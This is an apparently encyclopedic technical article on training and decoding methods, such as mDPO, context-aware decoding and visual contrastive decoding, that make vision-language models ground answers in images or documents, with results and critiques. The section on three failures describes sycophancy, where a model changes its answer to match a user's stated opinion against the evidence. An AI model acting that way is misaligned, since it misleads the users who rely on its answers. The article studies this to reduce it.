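# Counterfactual input contrasts as a training signal for grounding model outputs in evidence

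## When a model answers without using its evidence

Counterfactual input contrasts are a way of training language models to base their answers on the material that comes with a question, such as an image or a document. The evidence is the part of that material that should determine the answer. The training method scores a response under the true input and again under an altered input, in which the evidence is missing, corrupted, edited or replaced. It rewards the model when the response is more likely under the true input.

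The methods address an old weakness, which is that a model can answer from its prior instead of its evidence. The prior is the answer the model would give without the evidence, based on its training or the wording of the question. It is often right, so it is hard to notice when a model relies on it. Most of the research concerns vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also describes audio models that neglect the voice and robot-control models that neglect the instruction.

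### Preference training with the images removed

Much of the later work builds on a simple experiment in *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference examples. Each example had an image, a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They then repeated the run with every image deleted from the training data.

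The model trained without images scored about the same on MMHalBench as the one trained with them, and if anything slightly better. MMHalBench is a hallucination test in which GPT-4 grades free-form answers from zero to six. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model which responses people prefer in general, but very little about which response suits a given image. They called this "unconditional preference" and proposed an extra loss that compares the original image with a cropped one.

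The experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark. Standard DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so any contribution from the images would have been hard to detect. However, giving standard DPO more preference data did not steadily improve its scores, which also supports the experiment's conclusion.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A model asked for the color of a banana in a picture can answer from the pixels or from the usual association of bananas with yellow. If the banana is green, the two methods give different answers, and a reward for correctness favors using the pixels. But most bananas in a training set are yellow, and on those pictures both methods give the same answer and earn the same reward. If 19 in 20 training bananas are yellow, a model that always answers "yellow" is right 95% of the time.

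The banana example comes from *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), which studied an earlier generation of visual question answering systems. It reported that a model given only the question got about 44% of answers right on VQA v2, then a standard dataset, even though the dataset's makers had added similar images with different answers to weaken this shortcut. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell an ungrounded answer from a grounded one until a case arises in which the image matters.

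### Three failures

Context-ignoring means answering from the model's prior even though the input contains evidence that should decide the answer. Hallucination means stating something that the given evidence contradicts or does not support. Sycophancy means changing an answer to match the user's stated or implied opinion instead of the evidence.

These overlap, because context-ignoring and sycophancy describe where an answer came from, while hallucination describes how it fits the evidence. The banana separates them:

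| Picture | Question | Answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana | What color is it? | "Yellow", the same as with no picture | Context-ignoring and hallucination |
| Yellow banana | What color is it? | "Yellow", the same as with no picture | Context-ignoring only |
| Green banana | What color is it? | "Blue", after misreading the picture | Hallucination only |
| Green banana | I'd say it's yellow. What color is it? | "Yellow", though "green" without the remark | Sycophancy and hallucination |

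Each failure needs a different check. To find context-ignoring, one removes the image and sees whether the answer changes. To find sycophancy, one keeps the image and removes the user's remark. To find hallucination, one compares the answer with the image, which requires no second input. Some cases are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues found that Bunny, after standard DPO, often accepted a question's false description of the image. The model could have been deferring to the user or ignoring the image, and one answer is not enough to tell which.

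It is also hard to tell from the final answer alone whether a model misread the evidence or ignored it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) therefore first asks the model probe questions about the visual evidence, then collects the cases in which it gets the probes right and the final question wrong. In those cases the model had picked up the relevant detail, so the error arose somewhere between perceiving it and choosing an answer.

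How often current models answer without using their evidence depends heavily on the task. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an extra leg and asked them to count the legs. They were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. Newer models do far better on that benchmark. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna on a sample of 128 questions. Those figures cover the whole benchmark, including logos and flags, so they are not directly comparable with the leg-counting results.

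New tests can still produce low scores. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built images that contradict expectations, such as a chair with five legs, and six frontier models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. It kept only the items that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed, so these scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on unusual pictures in general. Color is one of the easier cases. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) showed recolored objects to five small models and asked what color each object was "here". The models named the color in the picture at least 86% of the time. The green banana illustrates the mechanism, but most of today's models would probably get it right.

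### How DPO and GRPO score a response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the tokens so far. A token's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and a response's log-likelihood is the sum over its tokens. If the three words of "It is green" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the response has a probability of 0.36 and a log-likelihood of about −1.02. Anyone with access to the probabilities can compute this score for any response paired with any input, even if the model didn't write the response. All the methods in this family rely on that.

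Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It uses two copies of a model: the one in training, p, and a frozen reference model, p₀, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training began. For an input x and a response y, let

g(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

This is how much likelier the response has become since training started. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

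loss = −log σ( β · g(y⁺) − β · g(y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β controls how far the model can move from the reference. At the start both gaps are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward that DPO derives from these likelihoods also contains a normalizing term, but it cancels in the subtraction because it depends only on the input x, which both responses share.

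The formula explains how training without images could work so well. The loss compares two responses, called a response pair, under a single input. If the preferred response is "green" and the rejected one is "yellow", the model can lower the loss by linking "green" to the pixels, or by making "green" more likely after this question regardless of what the picture shows. Preferred responses may also differ from rejected ones in length, tone or caution, and a model can learn to favor those qualities from the text alone.

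Group relative policy optimization (GRPO; Shao and colleagues, 2024) needs no ready-made pairs. The model samples several responses to one prompt, and a rule gives each a reward, typically for a correct final answer in the right format. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Thinking with Deltas*). If two of four responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the responses with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. Two correct answers get the same score, even if the model used the picture for one and answered the other from habit.

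Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment without images for this kind of training in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They ran GRPO on geometry problems with every training image replaced by a gray canvas, then tested the models with real images. Training with real images raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%, while training on gray canvases raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the gain from real images (95% interval, 64% to 92%). So the images did contribute here, unlike in the 2024 result, but they accounted for much less than the full gain.

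In one physics comparison, the gap disappeared. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a closely related algorithm and blacked out all the training images. On problems that appear entirely inside an image, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 13.0%, compared with 10.8% after training with the real images. They traced such gains to the remaining text. On a mathematics benchmark, blind training gained about 27 points when they deleted a quarter of the training text, and nearly zero when they deleted all the text.

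The trained models' gains still depended on images at test time. When Ye and colleagues also removed the test images, almost all the gain disappeared, even for the models trained on gray canvases. Those models had improved at something, perhaps reasoning or handling the question format, that helped only when a real picture supplied the facts. Reinforcement learning can also affect vision itself. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared GRPO with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same model and found that the part of the network that processes images was 1.93 points better at classifying pictures after GRPO.

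Whether a model learns to neglect an image depends on whether it can earn the reward without it. Ye and colleagues tested this with plots of labeled points and questions that can't be answered from the text alone, such as which x-coordinate belongs to the lowest point. With ordinary GRPO and a reward for correctness and format, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on new plots. A control run on gray canvases, compared at an earlier step, had gained essentially nothing. Ordinary training therefore allows a model to neglect the evidence but doesn't force it to. Few existing datasets rule out text-only answers as thoroughly as those plots, which is the main reason to change the training signal as well as the data.

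### The input contrast

The change is to compare inputs. For a response y, the input contrast is

log p(y | true input) − log p(y | altered input)

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.05 and "yellow" 0.80 without a picture. With the picture of the green banana, these probabilities become 0.90 and 0.04. The contrast for "green" is log(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9, and for "yellow" it is about −3.0. A model that ignored the picture would give the same probabilities both times, so every contrast would be zero.

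The same comparison works as a measurement. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) queries each model with and without the image and computes how far the image shifts the log-odds of the answer. This requires token probabilities, so the paper reports it only for open-weight models. For closed models, it reports how often a wrong answer given without the image stays the same when the image is included.

Training methods use altered inputs in three ways. The most direct is to score the same response under the original and altered inputs and train the model to widen the gap between the two scores. Wang and colleagues added this kind of input pair to DPO. A model cannot widen the gap by learning that an answer such as "green" is good in general, because that would raise both scores.

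An altered input can also be used to generate a rejected response. Given the question and a blurred or missing picture, a model tends to answer from its prior, perhaps writing "a ripe yellow banana". That text becomes the rejected response in an ordinary response pair, with a correct description as the preferred one, and training scores both under the true image. This is useful because the rejected response contains the mistakes this particular model is prone to. However, the altered input does not appear in the DPO loss, so the model can again learn from the wording that "yellow" is the losing answer.

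Finally, a method can use the contrast to weight tokens or rewards. In "the banana is green", removing the picture changes the probability of "green" but barely affects "the", so a method can concentrate the training signal on "green". *Evidence-RL* (2026) weights whole answers within GRPO. It blanks out the image region that probably holds the evidence, measures how far the answer's log-likelihood drops, and compares this with the drop from blanking other regions of similar size. Correct answers that depend more on the evidence region receive higher rewards.

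### Dependence is not correctness

A large contrast shows that the response depends on whatever differs between the two inputs, but not that the response is right. If the model misreads the green banana as blue, "blue" might have a probability of 0.60 with the picture and 0.01 without it. The contrast is then about 4.1, higher than the contrast for the correct answer above. Even a positive contrast for the correct answer may not be enough to make the model give that answer. If the picture raises "green" only from 0.05 to 0.20 while "yellow" stays at 0.70, the contrast for "green" is about 1.4, but the model still answers "yellow".

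Lietzow and colleagues found that models can make errors by relying on an irrelevant image. They showed models a blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry *usually* is. Accuracy on such items fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% because the models tended to name the color in the picture. More sensitivity to the image would have made those answers worse.

A small contrast is also ambiguous. For a yellow banana, the probability of "yellow" might rise from 0.80 without the picture to 0.95 with it, a contrast of only 0.17. The model may still have used the picture, which agreed with the prior. For these reasons, a contrast needs a separate check on whether the answer is true. *Evidence-RL* multiplies the reward for correctness by the evidence score, and a wrong answer can gain no more than a small tie-breaking bonus, however strongly it depends on the image.

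## Comparing likelihoods with and without the evidence at decoding time

The simplest use of the input contrast requires no training. For each token of an answer, a program runs an existing model with and without the evidence and adjusts the choice of token according to the difference in likelihoods. Several training methods use the same arithmetic, and tests of the decoding version have exposed weaknesses that also matter for those training methods.

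### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the language model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. LLaMA still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, relies on measuring the model's prior, which a program can do by removing the document, asking the question again and recording the model's probabilities.

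Let e be the evidence, q the question together with the tokens written so far, and y a candidate for the next token. Ordinary decoding uses the distribution p(y | e, q). Context-aware decoding multiplies it by a power of a ratio:

p̃(y | e, q) ∝ p(y | e, q) · [ p(y | e, q) / p(y | q) ]^α

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the products to add up to one. A token that the evidence made more likely has a ratio above one and gains probability, while one that it made less likely loses some. α sets the strength of this adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In logarithms, each token's score is its usual log-likelihood plus α times its input contrast. Programs usually compute this from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, as (1 + α) times the logit with the evidence minus α times the logit without it.

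Suppose a model sees the green banana and has to name its color:

| Next token | With picture | Without picture | Ratio | Product at α = 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| green | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 3.20 | 0.89 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would produce "yellow" here. Adding the contrast with any α above about 0.12 changes the output to "green". The picture alone raised the probability of "green" eightfold, but "yellow" remained more likely because of its strong prior. The method can only amplify a sensitivity to the evidence that the model already has. If the picture had left all the probabilities unchanged, every ratio would be one and the contrast would have no effect.

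Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents in which the correct answer has been replaced with a random name. The model has to give the name in the document. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 37.7% with the contrast at α = 1. Its accuracy on the original documents also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. For summarization they used α = 0.5, and an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one news dataset.

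The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-tuned model that already followed documents well. It improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the swapped documents and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having seen that question set in training. The drop also fits a simpler explanation, that the prior is often right on ordinary documents and subtracting it removes useful information. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a later attempt to prevent regressions when the context does not call for a correction.

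### The ratio as mutual information

The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the evidence, given the question. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent, and it is zero if they are. In the table, it is about 2.1 for "green" and about −0.5 for "yellow".

Dialogue researchers used the same quantity years earlier against a different problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that their chatbot's likeliest reply to "What is your name?" was "I don't know." That reply suits almost any message, so it is likely after all of them. They instead chose the reply T to a message S with the highest value of

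log p(T | S) − λ · log p(T)

When λ = 1, the formula gives the pointwise mutual information between reply and message. For a single token, context-aware decoding ranks the candidates in the same order as this formula with λ = α / (1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. Li and colleagues applied the formula only at decoding so that they could adjust λ without retraining the model.

The main side effect is that subtracting log p(T) penalizes fluent language as well as generic language, which made some replies ungrammatical. Applying the penalty only to the first few words of each reply reduced the problem.

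The banana example shows how this happens. Suppose "trombone" has a probability of 0.001 with the picture and one in ten million without it. The ratio is 10,000 and the product at α = 1 is 10, three times the product for "green". After rescaling, the model would answer "trombone" about 74% of the time. A tiny absolute change in the probability of an absurd token outweighs the real evidence because the token was so unlikely without the picture.

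A plausibility cutoff prevents this. Before applying the contrast, the program discards every token whose probability under the true input is below some fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and "yellow" on top at 0.55, the threshold is 0.055, so "trombone" drops out and "green" ends up at about 0.90. The cutoff can also discard the right answer. If "green" had a probability of only 0.05 with the picture, it would be removed before the contrast could raise it.

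### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, applied the formula to images, with that cutoff and α = 1. They added random noise to the picture instead of removing it. In their motivating example, a picture of a black banana, the model's probability for "black" fell as they added noise, until it favored "yellow" and "green". The noise therefore seemed to bring out the model's prior, which the program could then subtract.

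They tested the method mainly on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Half the questions name an object that is there. The rest name an absent object, chosen at random, because it is common, or, in the "adversarial" version, because it often appears alongside objects in the picture. Accuracy rose by up to 5.8 points. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects rose from 83.3% to 87.7%.

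Two details of that result became important later. First, the model recognized many more of the objects that were present (83.3%, up from 72.8%), but a slightly smaller share of its "yes" answers were right. Second, the baseline was direct sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Sampling is a poor way to answer yes/no questions, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% will still answer wrongly one time in ten.

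### The 2025 critique

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these gains did not come from reducing hallucination. They first repeated the comparison with greedy decoding. On the COCO questions with random absent objects, visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy only from 87.1% to 88.6%, and it raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that says "yes" too rarely benefits from anything that makes it say "yes" more often. On the adversarial questions of another dataset, GQA, the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

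The noisy picture caused this. When the model could not make out the objects, it mostly answered "no", so subtracting those scores raised the score for "yes" regardless of what the original picture contained.

To test whether a push toward "yes" could produce the gain by itself, Yin and colleagues built two controls that use no altered image. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the same COCO questions, the controls scored 87.6% and 89.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model, against 88.6% for visual contrastive decoding. With the 13-billion-parameter model, they scored 90.2% and 90.0%, against 89.2%. These results show that a shift in the yes/no balance is enough to match the gain, though Yin and colleagues do not estimate what share of the gain comes from that shift.

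A further control kept the plausibility cutoff and dropped the contrast. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With the cutoff, "yes" falls below the 9.12% threshold and is discarded, so the model always answers correctly. On GQA, across three models and three sets of questions, the cutoff alone raised accuracy over direct sampling by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for the full method.

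On average, the cutoff accounts for about 70% of the gain in that comparison. This is less than in the critique's summary, where the cutoff accounts for about 2.5% and "nearly all" of the improvement. But the remaining 30% is weak evidence for the contrast, because the full method also raised the share of "yes" answers in all of those tests. The contrast did worse on captions. With greedy decoding, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% when Yin and colleagues added the contrast.

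### Later tests

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the critique in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" and divided them into 257 wrong answers and 3,453 right ones. A useful contrast would lower the log-odds of "yes" for the wrong answers and leave them unchanged for the right ones. Visual contrastive decoding raised them by an average of 3.3 for the wrong answers and 3.6 for the right ones, and 96.5% of the wrong answers saw an increase. They also tried replacing the contrast with a constant added to the "yes" score on every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and outperformed all three contrastive methods they tested.

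They also tested captions with newer models. These are the percentages of captions that mention at least one absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which runs the model once per token, produced the fewest hallucinations on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. They partly attribute the failure to the altered inputs, which still let the model detect whether the object is there. Information available in both passes largely cancels in the subtraction.

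Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *CONCOR*. They agree that the cutoff and the yes/no balance distort the usual scores, so they built a test that avoids both. Each of 2,000 photographs comes with five named objects to choose from, and in the main version one of them is in the picture. The test compares the contrast for the true object with the average contrast for the absent ones, before any cutoff is applied. If the true object's contrast is larger, the method pushes the answer in the right direction.

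They compared four ways of altering the input on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right 71.1% of the time without any contrast:

| Method | What it alters | Contrast larger for the true object | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | Adds noise to the image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | Adds a misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
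| Self-introspective decoding | Keeps only the least relevant parts of the image | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Alters image features according to attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

So the critique holds for noisy images but not for every altered input. AvisC's contrast pointed the right way on at least 92% of questions across four models and two question formats. The misleading instruction was less dependable. On one version of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, its contrast pointed the right way only 5.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. The baseline again uses sampling, so part of each accuracy gain may come from a more concentrated distribution, though this doesn't affect the direction of the contrast. Also, all the models in this test date from 2023, and choosing among five listed objects is easier than writing a description.

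The main lesson for training is that the contrast measures everything that differs between the two passes, including a general tendency to answer "no" when a picture is unreadable. Decoding cannot separate that tendency from the effect of the evidence. Training has an advantage because the data can identify the correct response. When the correct answer is "no", the method can reward a larger contrast for "no", so a uniform push toward "yes" would raise the loss on half the examples.

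### From guidance to a training loss

Image generators use the same formula. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, a generator that draws from captions makes two predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without. It then moves further in the direction that the caption suggests:

guided logit = logit with caption + s · (logit with caption − logit without caption)

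When s = α, this is context-aware decoding, except that the caption is the evidence and the picture is the response. Developers rely on guidance because it makes pictures match their captions better, though it also makes them somewhat less varied.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, asked whether a model could learn to produce the guided distribution in a single pass. Nobody has training examples drawn from that distribution, but it differs from the ordinary one only by the ratio p(y | e) / p(y), where y is now a whole picture and e its caption. A standard way to learn such a ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish real picture–caption pairs from pairs with shuffled captions. An ideal classifier outputs the logarithm of this ratio, which is the pointwise mutual information between picture and caption.

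Condition contrastive alignment uses the model itself as the classifier. With g(y | e), as in DPO, for the change in log-likelihood relative to the frozen model p₀, the loss for a picture y, its own caption e and a shuffled caption e′ is

loss = −log σ( β · g(y | e) ) − w · log σ( −β · g(y | e′) )

The first term makes the picture likelier under its own caption. The second makes it less likely under a wrong one, and w sets the weight of that term. If the classifier is ideal and w is 1, then β · g equals the log ratio, which means that the trained model is proportional to

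p₀(y | e) · [ p₀(y | e) / p₀(y) ]^(1/β)

This is the guided distribution with strength 1/β. The derivation assumes a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, and it leaves out a normalizing constant. In practice, after one pass through the original training data, two quite different generators produced pictures about as good as those from guidance. This is evidence about picture quality, and it doesn't show that the loss would make a model answer questions from images.

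*V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) added visual guidance to DPO training for vision-language models to reduce their reliance on the language prior. Its synthetic training data included pairs of responses to the same image and pairs in which the image differs. *V-DPO* improved on its baselines across several hallucination benchmarks and gained most from the pairs with different images. This fits the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary response pairs. Their cropped-image loss addresses that weakness without starting from guidance.

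### Separating the image from the words before it

In a caption, unlike a one-word answer, the image affects a word both directly and through the words already written. After "a man in a yellow shirt training a", a model may assign a high probability to "dog" even if the dog is hidden. Comparing two complete captions mixes these two effects.

In *See or Guess*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a training loss for each case. They took photographs in which annotators had marked the region for each phrase, such as "black poodle", and covered that region with a black box. The captioning model then generated a caption for the covered picture, for example "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field."

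The first loss, based on the "total effect", compares two log-likelihoods of "black poodle" that are computed with different images and different text. The first is calculated given the true picture and the words before the phrase in the real caption. The second is calculated given the covered picture and averaged across all positions in the new caption. Training widens the gap between them.

The second loss, based on the "natural direct effect", keeps the words the same. It uses the caption of the covered picture both times and changes only the image, so any difference must come from the image itself. This is a true input contrast for the phrase, averaged over positions:

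average over i of [ log p(phrase | true image, first i words) − log p(phrase | covered image, first i words) ]

Cao and colleagues apply both losses in a second stage, after ordinary caption training, and mix them with the caption loss. This matters because neither contrast has an upper limit, so a model can keep widening the gap by making "black poodle" ever less likely for the covered picture. In DPO and condition contrastive alignment, the logistic function reduces the incentive to widen the gap as it grows.

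ClipCap, a compact captioning model, improved only slightly. On covered pictures from Flickr30k Entities, its hallucination score fell from 20.45 to 19.78 with the first loss and 19.64 with the second. Human ratings of faithfulness rose from 0.32 to 0.37 and 0.40, respectively. The second loss also did slightly better on COCO pictures, which suggests that holding the words fixed helps, but the differences are too small to confirm this. The test pictures had the same kind of black boxes as the training pictures, so the model may have learned how to handle black boxes without learning to describe ordinary photographs more faithfully.

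*DreamRealm* (2026) applies the idea to stronger models and realistic edits. Cui, Chai and colleagues collected wrong answers that Qwen3.5-9B tended to give, then edited the pictures so that each wrong answer became correct. One part of their loss computes a fixed response's average log-likelihood per token under every picture in the group and rewards the model when the matching picture gives the highest value. Accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual and language-driven errors, rose by 7.3 points. The full method also compares different responses to the same picture and trains directly on correct answers, so the gain cannot be attributed to the contrast between pictures alone.

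### What each version costs

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token, so a 200-token answer takes 400 predictions, and the program has to store the intermediate results of both passes. Some methods reduce this extra work. Self-introspective decoding, for example, repeats only the later layers, on a much shorter sequence of image tokens. The user also needs access to the model's scores for all plausible tokens, which rules out many commercial models.

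In training, the response already exists, so the model can score all its tokens in one pass. Adding an altered input to the loss therefore takes one more forward pass per example, however long the response, plus the computation to update the model from it. Methods with a frozen reference model also need a pass through that model. After training, generating an answer takes no more computation than usual. For image generators, Chen and colleagues estimate that classifier-free guidance adds about 10% to the computation for training and doubles it for sampling, while condition contrastive alignment adds about 1% to training and nothing to sampling.

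Training a model on the contrast takes less total compute than applying the contrast at decoding time if the model will answer many questions, but it fixes the strength of the contrast, α, in advance. At decoding time, a user can choose α = 0.5 for summaries, α = 1 for documents that contradict the model's prior, and α = 0 when the prior is more reliable than the document.

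## Preference training against a corrupted image

mDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, combines ordinary DPO with their cropped-image loss and a third loss that discourages the model from making the preferred response less likely. Several later methods for vision-language models start from these losses and change one or two of them.

### The three losses

Each training example has a question, an image e, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. mDPO adds e′, a random crop of the image. As before, g is the change in a response's log-likelihood relative to the frozen reference model. With the question left out of the notation, the three losses are

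response loss = −log σ( β · g(y⁺ | e) − β · g(y⁻ | e) )

conditional loss = −log σ( β · g(y⁺ | e) − β · g(y⁺ | e′) )

anchor loss = −log σ( β · g(y⁺ | e) − δ )

mDPO minimizes their sum, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0 by default.

The response loss is standard DPO, and the conditional loss compares the same response under two inputs. The difference between the two g terms in the conditional loss equals the response's input contrast in the trained model minus its input contrast in the frozen model, so the loss rewards the model for increasing the contrast, whatever its starting value. DPO's normalizing term no longer cancels because the two sides have different inputs, and mDPO leaves it out.

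### One training step

Suppose the picture shows a green banana on a table, and the crop contains only a corner of the table. The preferred response is "The banana is green" and the rejected one is "The banana is yellow". The trained model computes a log-likelihood for each of three combinations: the preferred response with the full picture, the rejected response with the full picture, and the preferred response with the crop. The frozen model does the same, which makes six log-likelihoods. The conditional loss uses the four for the preferred response, one for each picture under each model.

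The frozen model's scores are constants, so the gradient acts only on the trained model's three log-likelihoods. For each loss, the strength of the push is β · (1 − σ(z)), where z is the number inside σ. At the start of training z is zero and every push has a strength of 0.05:

| Loss | Preferred, full picture | Rejected, full picture | Preferred, crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
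| Conditional | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Anchor | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first two losses push log-likelihoods up and down equally throughout training, and only the anchor adds a net upward push. This matters because the same weights produce all three log-likelihoods, so an update that makes "The banana is green" less likely for the crop can also make it less likely for the full picture.

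### What the anchor does

The conditional loss depends only on the gap between its two terms. These two outcomes have the same gap:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| g for the full picture | +2 | −1 |
| g for the crop | −3 | −6 |
| Conditional loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Anchor loss | 0.598 | 0.744 |

In outcome A, the correct response has become about seven times more likely given the full picture. In outcome B, its probability given the full picture has fallen to 37% of its original value, and the gap has widened only because its probability given the crop has fallen even further. The conditional loss is −log σ(0.5) in both cases. The anchor loss differs between them because it depends only on the response's probability given the full picture.

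Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the preferred response's reward to be positive, but the formula only encourages this. The anchor's push is 0.045 in outcome A and 0.052 in outcome B, so it barely changes with the drop. At these settings, the anchor works much like adding a small amount of ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues trained both Bunny and a larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, on their 10,000 preference pairs, and used Object HalBench and AMBER as benchmarks alongside MMHalBench. In Object HalBench, models describe 300 images, and the metric is the share of responses that mention an absent object. AMBER's description task uses 1,000 images and measures a similar hallucination rate, along with coverage, the share of the objects in the picture that the description mentions.

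| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, % of responses | AMBER hallucination rate, % | AMBER coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA, before | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

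mDPO reduced hallucination on all three benchmarks for both models, while DPO's effects were small or mixed. In a human comparison of Bunny's answers on MMHalBench, experts judged mDPO's answer to be at least as good as DPO's 89% of the time.

Removing parts of the method from Bunny's training shows what each contributed:

| Losses used | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, % of responses |
|---|---|---|
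| All three | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| Response and conditional | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| Response and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| Response only (DPO) | 2.28 | 44.3 |

The conditional loss matters more than the anchor. Adding it to DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 10.0 points, while adding the anchor lowered it by 4.0. Adding both lowered it by 17.3 points, more than the sum of the two. This effect is clearer in the MMHalBench score, which rose by 0.22 with the conditional loss, 0.08 with the anchor, and 0.68 with both. One would expect this if, without the anchor, some of the contrast came from making the response less likely given the cropped image. Still, these are single training runs on one small model, and MMHalBench has only 96 questions.

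Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that push rewards down. Pushing the rejected response's reward below zero made little difference. When they also pushed down the preferred response's reward for the crop, the Object HalBench rate worsened from 27.0% to 34.7%. This may be because parts of a long response remain true of the crop, so penalizing the whole response trains the model against correct statements.

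### Changing the responses, the image or the target

Later methods differ mainly in how they compare responses, how they damage the image, and whether they protect the preferred response's likelihood:

| Method | Comparison of responses | Altered image | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Whole responses | Random crop | Anchor |
| CHiP | Whole responses, changed segments and tokens | Noise over the whole image | None |
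| MFPO | Whole responses | Noise on regions named in the text | Margin loss |
| PEA-DPO | Average per token | Mask over distinctive parts | None |

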